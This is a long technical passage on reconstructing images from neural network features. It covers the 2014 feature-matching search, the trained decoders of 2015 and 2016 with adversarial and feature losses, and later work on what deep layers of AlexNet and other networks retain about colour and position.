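Another experiment split the features by channel. AlexNet's first two convolutional layers consist of two groups of filters that do not exchange information. Reconstructions from one group contained mainly colour, and those from the other contained sharper edges and brightness. The first version of the paper, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, describes the groups as tuned to low-frequency colour (broad areas of colour) and high-frequency luminance (fine differences in brightness). The training procedure did not specify this division.

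Many reconstructions from the deep layers had large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the green comes from the network, because the prior treats all three colour channels equally. When they gradually removed the prior, the picture turned into noise but the green stayed. Green also appeared in reconstructions of ten more images that contained none, and in reconstructions from another network trained on the MIT Places collection of scenes.

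If this is right, a reconstruction can contain something that comes from neither the photograph nor the prior. Green areas seem to fit these networks' features even when the photograph had none. A green background in a reconstruction from a deep layer is therefore poor evidence of grass in the photograph, although the hand-written prior did not produce the green.

### Sharper and deeper networks

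The 2016 follow-up extended the experiments to two networks from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. VGG-M is similar to AlexNet but has more filters, which are smaller and more closely spaced in the first layers. VGG-VD-16 is much deeper and uses only 3 × 3 filters.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also revised the method. They kept the soft penalty on pixel values but added a hard limit, and they made the penalty treat a pixel's three colour values together because the old version might have biased the colours slightly. They also adopted jitter from Google's "inceptionism" pictures of 2015, which means shifting the image by a small random amount before each step. Jitter compensates for the network's coarse sampling and usually gives crisper results. The search ran for 300 steps with jitter and then 50 without.

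Reconstructions from VGG-M were sharper and more detailed than those from AlexNet. In VGG-VD-16, detail disappeared much more gradually from layer to layer. Reconstructions from its last three convolutional layers were comparable to those from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, even though about three times as many layers come before them. The nose and eyes of a fox were also clearer in reconstructions from VGG-VD-16 than in those from VGG-M.

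Repeating the reconstruction showed which details these deep layers did not retain. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from one late convolutional layer of VGG-VD-16 had the legs in slightly different positions each time. Those of an abstract painting kept its overall texture, but the number, position and direction of the edges varied, as did the colours of the patches. Reconstructions from FC7 contained several spoonbills or monkeys. The search also tended to enlarge parts of the image. The monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of the painting were about 70% larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers do not distinguish an image from a scrambled set of its parts.

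### Matches that look like nothing

The main objection to the method is that the features alone do not lead to a recognizable picture, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's own results show. With a weaker prior (λ_V = 0.5), the reconstruction's logits match the target more closely than with the strong prior, with an error of 5.3% against 8.5%, but the image barely resembles a natural one. They say the network has "strong non-natural confounders", meaning unnatural images whose features closely match those of a natural image. Many images therefore match the target, and the prior determines which of them the search returns.

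The follow-up tested how much the prior helps people understand the reconstructions. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research compared images reconstructed from four layers of AlexNet with no prior, a weak prior or a strong prior, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Some prior was always better than none, and for the deepest layers people strongly preferred the strong one.

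Later critics disagreed about the prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered it too limited, because reconstructions from AlexNet's fully connected layers still did not look much like natural images. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) objected to using any prior, since the results are then "not fully faithful to the model". Both identified a real drawback. A richer prior makes better pictures but can add content that the features never contained.

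The 2014 reconstructions are better evidence of what the features retain than of what they lose. The weak prior, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, contains no information about the shape of a flamingo, so when one appears in a reconstruction, its shape must come from the features and the network. When a detail is missing, the features may have lost it, but the penalty may also have smoothed it away, or the search may have found a different image that matches the features. In 2015, researchers disputed whether the deep layers had really lost colour and position.

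Experiments with newer networks show that an image can also match the original closely in pixels without matching it closely in features. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs, then searched for images that matched the noisy features. They used VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG-VD-16, and two more recent image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. Their prior was the structure of an untrained image-generating network, so it contained nothing learned from photographs.

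Onoo and colleagues measured distance as 1 minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no relation. In VGG19's early layers, images reconstructed from features that noise had moved by as much as 0.7 were still within 0.1 of the original. Early and middle layers of DINOv2 and early layers of CLIP gave similar results. These layers contain many overlapping measurements of the same image, and random errors in them largely cancel out. The prior alone doesn't explain the results, because when they removed the network and applied the same test directly to noisy pixels, they could recover the image only at much lower noise levels. A picture reconstructed from a middle layer can therefore be nearly perfect despite a feature-space error of 20%, while one reconstructed from AlexNet's logits was scrambled at an error of 8.5%.

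Researchers still use the search to inspect new networks. *Hypersolid* (2026), which presents a way to train image encoders, inverts their embeddings by adjusting pixels under a total variation penalty. The search starts with a 28 × 28 pixel image and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, taking 4,000 steps at each size and occasionally blurring the image slightly to remove noise. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain recordings, uses three methods to invert the same features: direct pixel search, an untrained generating network, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. If an object appears only with the diffusion model, it probably comes from that model's training on photographs.

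### Tracing a feature instead of matching it

In *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026), an independent researcher, rejects matching altogether. Shu argues that a match does not identify the image the features came from, because the starting noise, the prior and the search path determine which image is found. The search also uses the network's derivatives at its own candidate images, never at the photograph that produced the features.

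Shu's method traces the features back through the network using the derivatives at the original photograph. Between two neighbouring points in the network, the matrix of local derivatives, J, describes how a small change in the earlier activations affects the later ones, h. Backpropagation multiplies h by the transpose Jᵀ. This shows which earlier activations h depends on but does not recover their values. If a layer multiplies its input by 10, an input of 2 becomes 20, and backpropagation turns the 20 into 200 instead of 2.

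A correction factor of 1/100 would repair this example. In a real network the correction is a matrix G, which Shu fits by least squares on several thousand images, usually 4,096. The method then checks the estimate by sending it forward again through J, and uses a second fitted matrix D to correct the remaining error:

y⁰ = G Jᵀh / C, y = y⁰ + D Jᵀ(h − J y⁰),

where C is the number of channels. The estimate y then takes the place of h for the next step back, until the method reaches the pixels. After the fitting, a new image needs only one backward pass.

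Shu compared this with a matching search on 16 photographs, using the 18-layer network ResNet18. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Matching search | Shu's method |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original in pixels | 0.035 | 0.939 |
| Time per image | 24.4 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

The search had matched the target features with a similarity of 0.958, but the images it produced from three different starts had an average similarity of only 0.101 to one another. This confirms the old objection that, in a deep layer, an almost perfect match in features can leave the individual pixels almost undetermined.

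However, the new method's high score does not show that the features contain the photograph. Shu tested this by combining the features of one image, A, with the derivatives from another, B. On ResNet18, the result came almost entirely from B, with a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. The features had more influence on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, but its results still resembled B more than A.

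This is a more general form of the problem with DeconvNet's switches. The derivatives of a ReLU network depend on the position of each maximum and also on which units were active for that photograph in every layer on the path.

Shu does not claim to reconstruct an image from its features alone, and warns that similarity to the original is not a measure of correctness. The features do have some influence, since setting them to zero gives an empty result and selecting different channels gives different pictures. The method may therefore help show what a chosen channel responds to in a known photograph. In a separate test, altering groups of channels that favoured the network's prediction weakened that prediction more than altering random groups did. But that test acted on the channels directly, so it does not show that the pictures represent them correctly.

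The matching search is still the relevant experiment for finding out what a layer retains, because it receives no information about the particular photograph except its features. Its low pixel similarity does not count against it, since a reconstruction that moved a flamingo to the other side of the picture would also score badly. Needing only the features also matters in practice. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that receive features from a camera but never the image. Such a server could run the 2014 search if it had the network's weights, but not Shu's method, which needs the photograph.

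## 2015: training a network to predict the image

In 2015 Dosovitskiy and Brox, at the University of Freiburg, replaced the search with trained decoders. The decoders learned from the ImageNet training photographs both which images go with which features and what photographs usually look like, so they needed no hand-written image prior. They recovered colours that the 2014 search had not recovered from the last layers of AlexNet, but they also produced correct colours from features that contained no colour.

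### Why the best decoder returns an average

To train a decoder for one layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the photographs through AlexNet and recorded the features of each one at that layer. They then adjusted the decoder's weights w to minimize

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(Φ(xᵢ), w)‖²,

where f is the image that the decoder outputs. AlexNet's own weights stayed fixed. Every layer needed a separate decoder, and training took between 15 and 60 passes through the photographs.

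The squared error determines what the decoder learns to output. Take all the natural images that produce the same features φ, and let m be their average, weighted by how likely each image is. If the decoder outputs the image y for these features, its expected error over those images is

E‖x − y‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − y‖².

Expanding the square also gives a term 2(m − y)·E(x − m), but this is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero. The decoder cannot change E‖x − m‖², and ‖m − y‖² is smallest when y = m, so the best possible output is m, the expected pre-image. The decoder can give a different output for each φ, so the argument holds for all feature vectors at once.

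The remaining error, E‖x − m‖², is the variance of the pixels among images with the same features. It appears in the picture as blur. Suppose that, given the features, an edge between black and white is equally likely to be in any of five neighbouring positions. The average of the five images rises from black to white in five steps of 20%. If the features determined the edge's position, the average would have a single sharp step. The width of the blur therefore corresponds to the range of positions consistent with the features.

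However, blur does not show what the individual images look like. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, call it a useful but coarse measure. They point out that minimizing squared error assumes that, across the possible images, pixels vary independently and all by the same amount. In real alternatives, pixels change together, as when a whole leg moves to the left. Nash and colleagues trained a model that generates many different images for the same features, and compared these with the output of a decoder trained to minimize squared error. On two sets of small photographs, the generated images varied more at the deeper layers, where the decoder's output was also blurrier.

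### From 1,000 scores to a picture

The decoder for FC8, AlexNet's last layer, produces an image from the layer's 1,000 logits. Three fully connected layers turn the logits into 4,096 numbers, which the decoder rearranges into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 numbers at each position. Five up-convolutional layers then enlarge the grid.

| Stage of the FC8 decoder | Output |
|---|---|
| Input (logits) | 1,000 |
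| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each |
| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 |
| First up-convolution | 8 × 8 × 256 |
| Second up-convolution | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Third up-convolution | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| Fourth up-convolution | 64 × 64 × 32 |
| Fifth up-convolution | 128 × 128 × 3 |

An up-convolution doubles the width and height of the grid. It replaces each number with a 2 × 2 block that has the number in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, then applies 5 × 5 filters, which fill in the gaps. A "leaky" ReLU follows each layer and multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero.

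These layers have about 40 million weights, nearly all in the fully connected part, and these weights contain everything the decoder has learned about photographs.

Once trained, the decoder needs only one forward pass per image, which took about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card. The search took about 6 seconds. The decoder also does not need the derivatives of the features, so it can invert features for which no useful derivatives exist. Dosovitskiy and Brox mention inverting recordings from a real brain as one possible use.

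### Lower errors on the old descriptors

Dosovitskiy and Brox first tested the method on HOG, SIFT and a third hand-designed descriptor. For SIFT, they used only the points that the standard software selects, about 3,000 in one example image. They divided the image into cells of 4 × 4 pixels. Each cell with a point held 133 numbers, 128 from the descriptor and five for the point's exact position, orientation and scale, and the other cells held zeros. From this sparse input, the decoder produced a natural-looking and only slightly blurred picture.

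The third descriptor, local binary patterns (LBP), records whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is brighter than the pixel. It sorts these patterns into 58 types and counts them in cells of 16 × 16 pixels. A small change in a pixel usually leaves all the counts the same, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide a search for the image.

The table shows the image-space error, where 1 is the average distance between two test images.

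| Features | Method | Image-space error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles (paired dictionary) | 0.61 |
| HOG | Feature-matching search | 0.63 |
| HOG | Trained decoder | 0.24 |
| SIFT | Trained decoder | 0.28 |
| LBP | Trained decoder | 0.38 |

An error of 0.61 is not much better than that of a method that ignores the features and always returns the mean image. The squared distance between two random images is on average twice the squared distance from an image to the mean of all images, so such a method would score about 1/√2, or 0.71. The two earlier methods did only slightly better than that.

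Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge that the decoder has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only one of the three methods trained to minimize image-space error. The search had beaten HOGgles by a wide margin on feature-space error, which it was designed to minimize, but the two were about equal on image-space error.

### Green grass from grey images

Dosovitskiy and Brox converted every image to greyscale before computing the three descriptors, but trained the decoders to output the original colour image. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas grey, such as people in one of the photographs, and sometimes produced a wrong colour. The decoders for the three descriptors usually produced the same colours.

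The expected pre-image explains both the green and the grey. Nearly all photographs with the texture of grass are green in that area, so their average is green too. Clothes with the same folds and edges may be red, blue or white, and the average of many colours is close to grey. A definite colour in the reconstruction therefore shows only that photographs with such features usually have that colour. The decoder would very probably return a green lawn even for a greyscale photograph of a lawn painted purple.

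Agreement between the three decoders does not make the colours more trustworthy, because all three learned from the same photographs and could make the same mistake.

HOG should not contain the absolute brightness of an image, but the decoder still made dark regions dark. HOG's scaling step includes a small constant that might have let some information about brightness through. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by multiplying all pixel values by 10 or by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder was not getting the actual brightness from the descriptor. They suggest that it used the content of the scene and added up edges across the image, since a series of edges from dark to bright implies that one side is brighter than the other. To make this possible, they gave the decoder a branch that combines information from large regions, which they found crucial for estimating brightness.

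A correct colour or brightness in the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features contain that information. A better test is to change the colour or brightness of the input image and see whether the reconstruction changes too.

### What came back from AlexNet

AlexNet receives colour images, so its features could contain colour at every layer. Reconstructions from its convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, though they gradually lost fine detail. Quality dropped clearly between CONV5, the last convolutional layer, and FC6, the first fully connected one. Reconstructions from FC7 and FC8 were blurry, but even these had the right colours and the large objects in roughly the right places. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that deep features are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect.

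Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 paper reports that the error is about twice as high when images are reconstructed from FC6 as when they are reconstructed from CONV5. In the figures they published in 2016, it is about one and a half times as high.

| Layer | Trained decoder | Feature-matching search |
|---|---|---|
| CONV5 | 35% | 71% |
| FC6 | 51% | 80% |
| FC7 | 56% | 82% |
| FC8 (logits) | 58% | 84% |

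Here too, the mean image would score about 71%. In squared error, the decoder removes roughly three quarters of the mean image's error at CONV5 but only about a third at FC8. The decoder can therefore recover a rough colour version of the photograph from the logits, but most of the pixel variation remains unexplained.

The search does no better than the mean image at CONV5 and worse at the deeper layers, although its pictures clearly show parts of the right objects. As with the shifted stripes, a sharp object in the wrong place adds more pixel error than leaving the object out. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, saw the same effect in a newer object-detection network, where reconstructions from the last stages had a larger pixel error than the mean image but still showed recognizable objects.

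Some of the reconstruction error comes from the decoder, not the features. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox added more convolutional layers to the FC6 decoder and again trained it on pixel error alone. The error fell from 51% to 46% with the same features. The blur in the 2015 pictures is therefore an upper limit on how much the features leave undetermined.

### How much the classification objective discards

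A reconstruction from FC6 could be poor because 4,096 numbers are too few to describe a photograph, or because AlexNet uses them for something else. To distinguish between these explanations, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same architecture, but let AlexNet's weights change so that it and the decoder learned together to reproduce the image.

The autoencoders did much better than the original AlexNet at the higher layers. They reproduced the image almost perfectly from CONV5. Their pictures from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than AlexNet's. So 4,096 numbers can hold much more of a photograph than FC6 does. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the difference in reconstruction quality as an estimate of how much image information is lost because AlexNet was trained to classify.

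The gap probably overstates the loss, because training an autoencoder also arranges its features so that its decoder can use them. AlexNet's training did not do this, so some of what looks lost may still be in its features in a form that this decoder could not use.

The autoencoders had their lowest error at CONV4, not at CONV1. This does not contradict the rule that later layers cannot add information about the image, because each depth had its own separately trained autoencoder. The four-pixel steps and the pooling in AlexNet's first layer lose fine detail in every autoencoder. When Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the four-pixel steps, the error fell a great deal. They suggest that the deeper autoencoders could learn a better image prior and so fill in the detail more sharply.

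Rathjens and colleagues later tested the effect of the training objective more directly. They retrained two networks on a weighted sum,

λ × (reconstruction error) + (1 − λ) × (error on the network's own task),

with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. One was the Detection Transformer (DETR), which finds and labels objects, and the other was the Vision Transformer (ViT), which classifies images. As λ fell, the networks became better at their tasks and the reconstructions became worse. The effect was much stronger in DETR than in ViT, so the amount that a network discards depends on more than whether its task requires the detail.

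### The recoloured apple

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the colours in the reconstructions from the FC8 logits came from the features by changing the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue version. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate (probability 0.93), the green one as a Granny Smith apple (0.99) and the blue one as a croquet ball (0.96). The reconstructions had the right colour in all three cases.

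A decoder that relied on its prior would not have made an apple blue, so the blue apple is much better evidence than the green grass. But the class changed along with the colour, and the decoder could in principle have learned that "croquet ball" often means something round and blue.

Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore also altered the logits, either keeping the five largest and setting the other 995 to zero, or setting only the five largest to zero. Removing the top five changed the reconstruction little, while keeping only the top five made it clearly worse, so the colour was not coming mainly from the predicted class.

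They connect this with "dark knowledge", from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A trained classifier gives every wrong class a small probability, but some of these probabilities are much larger than others. Their relative sizes contain information about how the classifier generalizes, which a smaller network can learn from. They can also contain information about the image. A red car and a blue car might both get their highest score for "convertible", but the red one might get a slightly higher score for "fire engine". Hundreds of such differences could together specify a colour.

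One of the two altered versions removes 995 numbers and the other removes only five, and the decoder had seen neither kind of input in training. If a reconstruction stays good after a change, the decoder did not need the removed numbers. A worse reconstruction may be due to lost information or just to the unfamiliar input. The result of removing the top five is therefore solid, but the poor pictures from the top five alone are harder to interpret.

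Rathjens and colleagues avoided this problem when they studied DETR's predictions. They used one decoder for the full set of class scores and another for only the top class of each object. Both decoders also received the objects' positions. The pictures made from the top class alone showed more stereotyped objects. In one, a dark shape like a second person appeared next to a horse, where the photograph showed nothing.

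They also repeated the recolouring test on a large scale. They changed the hue of single objects in photographs or turned them grey, then reconstructed the images from successive stages of both networks. The new colours appeared in ViT's reconstructions at every stage. In DETR's, they were visible at the first stage, faded at the second and almost gone by the third. In these later reconstructions, a green stop sign came out red and a grey giraffe came out yellow.

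Rathjens and colleagues attribute this to DETR, which they describe as moving towards typical colours. But the decoders for greyscale descriptors show that a decoder can also supply the typical colour when the features no longer contain the real one. Either way, DETR's later features lack the object's actual colour. A separate test supports this: recolouring whole images lowered ViT's accuracy but did not affect DETR's detections.

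Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the logits and the class probabilities as equivalent. This is nearly true, since the softmax removes only a constant shared by all the logits, but that constant can affect the reconstruction. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* reports that shifting all the logits by a constant changed mainly the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction, for a classifier trained adversarially, that is, to resist small worst-case changes to its input.

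### Which units are active

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran two further tests of how the features store the image. In the first, they binarized the features by setting every non-zero value to one positive number, chosen to keep the vector's length the same. For example, (0, 2, 0, 6, 3) has length 7 and becomes roughly (0, 4, 0, 4, 4). The logits can be negative, so for those they kept the signs.

Binarizing the features hardly affected the reconstructions from FC6, and affected those from FC7 only slightly more. Nearly all the information the decoder used from FC6 was therefore in the pattern of which units were active, which takes at most 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. Unfamiliar inputs were not a problem in this test, because the decoder worked on the binarized features without retraining.

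In the second test, they set a random half of the values to zero and rescaled the rest. This is dropout, which AlexNet's designers used during training to make the network less dependent on single units. It damaged the reconstructions more than binarization did, even in the layers trained with dropout.

When Dosovitskiy and Brox binarized the features and also removed a random half of them, the reconstructions from FC6 and FC7 became much worse. Removing the weakest half instead caused only a small loss. They suggest that the size of a value in these layers indicates how important the feature is, although the reconstruction does not depend much on its exact size.

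The autoencoders were very sensitive to both changes, so the on-off code is not a general property of this architecture. It appeared only in the network trained to classify with dropout, and the comparison does not separate the effect of classification training from that of dropout.

### Between two photographs, and from none

Dosovitskiy and Brox also mixed the features of two photographs,

(1 − t) Φ(x₁) + t Φ(x₂),

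and decoded the result while t rose from 0 to 1. At CONV5 the pictures looked like one photograph laid over the other. At FC6 one image gradually changed shape into the other. This fits the architecture, since CONV5 still has a grid of positions and each position's features are mixed separately. FC6 has no grid, so its numbers can describe properties of the whole image.

However, the mixture may not be the features of any real image, so much of the smooth change at FC6 could come from the decoder. Another experiment shows how much a decoder can add. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each feature at random from the values it had taken over 4,096 images, independently of the other features. The resulting vectors did not correspond to any photograph. The decoder for CONV5 turned them into something like abstract art, but those for the fully connected layers produced fairly realistic images.

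The same procedure produced much less natural images with the autoencoders. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that reconstruction from AlexNet's features requires a strong image prior. An autoencoder's features specify more of the image, so its decoder has less to fill in.

### Two answers about colour and position

These results seemed to contradict the scattered flamingos that Mahendran and Vedaldi had recovered from the same network's last layers. According to Dosovitskiy and Brox, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produced sharper pictures than their own method did, but completely lost colour and position.

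A small example shows how both results can be right. Suppose that an image has a shape s and a colour c, each between 0 and 1, and that the features are

Φ(s, c) = (s, 0.05c).

The search looks for an image with matching features, but once it has the right shape, even the worst choice of colour leaves a mismatch of only 0.05. If the search stops near that level, the colour it returns depends on the starting noise and the image prior. A decoder trained on many pairs of images and features learns to multiply the second number by 20, and recovers the colour exactly. For comparison, the search's feature-space error for AlexNet's logits was 8.5%, large enough that faint traces of colour could be lost.

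The difference would remain even with a perfect match, because the search may return an image that is not a natural photograph. A scrambled picture with three flamingos could have exactly the same logits as a photograph with one on the left. A decoder averages only over natural images, so the scrambled picture does not affect its output. If every real photograph with those logits has the bird on the left, the decoder can still place it correctly.

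The search therefore finds images with nearly the same features, including unnatural ones. Its results show that a large change in colour or position can have little effect on the deep features. The decoder shows what can be predicted about an ordinary photograph from those features, even when the relevant differences in them are small. For example, AlexNet's deep features can barely change when a bird moves, yet still contain enough information to predict where it was.

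Mahendran and Vedaldi replied in 2016 that a trained decoder may return an average pre-image, which is less useful than a set of different pre-images for studying what the features do not determine. The average is usually not a pre-image itself, because it produces different features from the original image. When Dosovitskiy and Brox fed the reconstructions from their larger FC6 decoder back into AlexNet, the feature-space error was 79%, compared with 19% for the search. The blurry reconstructions had the right colours, but their features were almost as far from those of the originals as the features of random photographs would be.

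The 2015 result is also limited to rough position. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* later used a much sharper decoder on the logits of ResNet-152, a deeper classifier. The decoder mostly recovered colour, texture and background, but not the exact positions of objects or the direction they faced. Given the same logits and different random noise, it often produced mirror images, with a dog's body sometimes to the left of its face and sometimes to the right. It almost never turned a picture upside down. The classifier's training included mirrored and shifted copies of the photographs, which may explain why it lost these particular details.

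## 2016 and 2017: learned image priors and realistic reconstructions

The 2015 decoder produced blurry pictures because it was trained only to minimize pixel error, which is lowest for the average of all the images that could have produced the features. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a similar decoder, with a few more layers, on a different measure of error. Its reconstructions were sharp and often looked like photographs, even when it received only the output of AlexNet's last layer, but the details it invented looked as real as those it recovered.

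### A loss with three terms

The new decoder learned to minimize a weighted sum of three errors:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img.

The pixel term, L_img, is the old squared error between the reconstruction and the photograph.

The feature term compares the two images after a fixed network, the comparator C, has turned each of them into features. If G(φ) is the image that the decoder produces from the features φ of a photograph x, then

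L_feat = Σᵢ ‖C(G(φᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖².

Most experiments used AlexNet up to CONV5 as the comparator, regardless of which layer the decoder was inverting. Moving a whisker by two pixels changes the pixel values considerably but the CONV5 features only slightly. The decoder can therefore draw a sharp whisker in roughly the right place without a large penalty, whereas training on pixel error alone favours a smear.

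The adversarial term is a learned image prior. It comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A second network, the discriminator D, receives both real photographs and reconstructions, and learns to output the probability that an image is real. The decoder's penalty is

L_adv = −Σᵢ log D(G(φᵢ)).

A reconstruction that the discriminator rates as 50% likely to be real adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one that it rates at 1% adds 4.6. The two networks train at the same time, so when the decoder stops making one visible mistake, the discriminator learns to detect others. The discriminator averages its measurements over the whole image, so it responds mainly to whether edges and textures look natural, not to whether an animal has the right number of legs.

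Dosovitskiy and Brox weighted the feature term by 0.01, the adversarial term by 100 and the pixel term by 0.000002. The feature and pixel terms add up errors over many positions in the image, so the adversarial term's larger weight does not mean that it dominates. Adversarial training is unstable, so they paused the discriminator's training whenever it got too far ahead of the decoder.

They then removed terms one at a time and reconstructed images from FC6.

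| Terms in the loss | Reconstructions from FC6 |
|---|---|
| Pixel only | Blurry |
| Pixel and adversarial | Sharp, but with objects that were not in the photograph |
| Pixel and feature | Very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial | Similar to the full loss, but training was harder to tune |
| All three | Best |

The second row shows the effect of a prior when too little ties the output to the photograph. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both terms, so the decoder produced realistic but wrong objects. The third row shows, as the 2014 search did, that matching features does not exclude unnatural images.

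The comparator also affects which details the decoder reproduces. In the first version of the paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the loss on autoencoders that compressed small images. With AlexNet as the comparator, fine details such as flower petals and a ship's sails came out damaged, possibly because the filters in AlexNet's first layer move four pixels at a time. With another comparator, trained to be insensitive to changes of colour, the reconstructions did not preserve the exact colours. A decoder trained this way can therefore get a detail wrong because the comparator is insensitive to it, even if the features given to the decoder contain that detail.

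The comparator does not need labelled training data, though. Dosovitskiy and Brox also used a network trained on unlabelled video and an AlexNet with random weights as comparators. The trained AlexNet's CONV5 features gave the best pictures, but the other two also preserved the main characteristics of the image.

Other researchers used feature matching for different purposes at about the same time. For style transfer, Leon Gatys and colleagues searched for an image that matched the deep features of a photograph and the feature statistics of a painting, which gave the photograph's scene in the painting's style. Justin Johnson and colleagues trained a network to do this in a single pass, and used a similar loss to enlarge small images. They didn't need an adversarial term because their loss included features from early layers, which contain enough detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox argue that omitting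 the adversarial term works when a nearly perfect result is possible, but not when the decoder receives features as invariant as those of AlexNet's last layers.

### Errors in pixels and in features

Dosovitskiy and Brox did not expect their sharper pictures to have a lower pixel error, and their zebra-stripe example shows why. If black is 0 and white is 1, shifting the stripes by one stripe's width makes every pixel wrong by 1, while replacing them with plain grey makes every pixel wrong by only 0.5.

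The autoencoders showed the same effect. The new loss, with AlexNet as the comparator, gave a higher image-space error than training on squared pixel error (21.5% against 15.3%) but preserved more texture. A simple classifier trained on the compressed codes was also more accurate with the new loss, at 52.3% against 34.6%.

They measured both errors for the inversion of AlexNet. Each cell below gives the image-space error first and then the feature-space error, both as percentages of the average distance between two test images.

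| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-matching search (2014) | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Trained decoder (2015) | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| Larger decoder, pixel term only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| Decoder with all three terms (2016) | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

This table most clearly measures the difference between the two inverses. The search, which approximates the right inverse, has the lowest feature-space error at every layer. The decoders trained on pixels, which approximate the left inverse, have the lowest image-space error. The 2016 decoder comes between them on both measures. Dosovitskiy and Brox call its reconstructions from CONV5 nearly perfect, although their pixel error is higher than that of the blurrier 2015 pictures.

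No method is best on both measures because minimizing each error requires a different image. The expected pre-image has the lowest possible pixel error, but its features are usually wrong, as the 79% for the larger decoder shows. A natural image with exactly the right features would have no feature-space error, but it would often differ from the original.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, calculated how much such a choice costs. Let x be the original, m the average of all natural images with the same features, and x′ one of those images drawn at random according to how likely each is. The deviations of x and x′ from m are independent and average to zero, so

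E‖x − x′‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖x′ − m‖² = 2 E‖x − m‖².

A random natural pre-image therefore has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. In the two-pixel example, the average (2, 2) had an expected error of 2, and the real photograph (3, 1) had an expected error of 4.

The errors in the table are distances, not squared distances, so the factor is √2, or about 1.41. At FC6 one decoder reached 46%, so random natural pre-images would score about 65% at most. The 2016 decoder's 55% is within this limit, but the search's 80% is far above it. Choosing one natural image among many therefore explains only part of the search's high pixel error. The search's images differ from the original more than natural pre-images typically would, which fits the multiplied and displaced flamingos of 2014.

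The 2016 reconstructions are not close matches in feature space either. At FC6, their features are about half as far from the target as those of a random photograph. This is probably partly because the loss compared CONV5 features rather than FC6 features. The decoder also produces its image in one pass, while the search repeatedly corrects its result. Still, the mismatch seems to affect mostly details that the decoder does not use. When Dosovitskiy and Brox repeatedly fed a reconstruction back into AlexNet and decoded its features, the pictures changed significantly only after four to eight rounds. With a decoder trained on pixels alone, they changed quickly.

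### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli also proved, more generally, that near the limit of what any method can achieve, lower error means less realism. They measured realism by how well the best possible observer could tell a method's outputs from real images. The result holds for every measure of error, including distances between deep features, though better measures can make the tradeoff milder.

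Returning the single most likely image does not avoid the problem. Blau and Michaeli showed this by adding noise to pictures made up of 100 small images, mostly handwritten digits with some blanks. As the noise increased, a method that always chose the most likely original for each small image returned more and more blanks. Each blank was a valid image, but the results contained far more of them than the original pictures did.

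The same conflict appears with current networks. Perera and colleagues trained a decoder that starts near a predicted average and adds detail in steps. The table shows its results on features from ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, using one step, which gives roughly the average, and using twenty.

| | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) | 21.87 | 20.78 |
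| Distance between features | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Difference from real photographs as a group (FID) | 50.75 | 4.19 |

The 1.09 dB loss in PSNR corresponds to about 29% more squared error, well below the limit of 100%. In return, the distance between the features halved and the pictures became much more realistic.

### Convincing mistakes

A blurry reconstruction at least shows where the features don't determine the image. Suppose 60% of the natural images with certain features show a dog and 40% show a fox. A decoder trained on pixel error blends the two, so a viewer can see that the animal is unclear. A decoder trained for realism has to produce a definite animal. If it always produces the dog, it is wrong in 40% of cases, and a viewer can't tell which ones from the picture alone.

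Dosovitskiy and Brox point out one example in which their decoders generated dogs from FC7 and FC8. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a decoder trained on its photographs has been trained on many pictures of dogs. A convincing muzzle is therefore weak evidence that the features specified one. The same caution applies to their conclusion that even the class probabilities contain rich information about texture, colour and position. The 2015 tests with recoloured apples support the claim about colour, but a realistic texture might come from the decoder.

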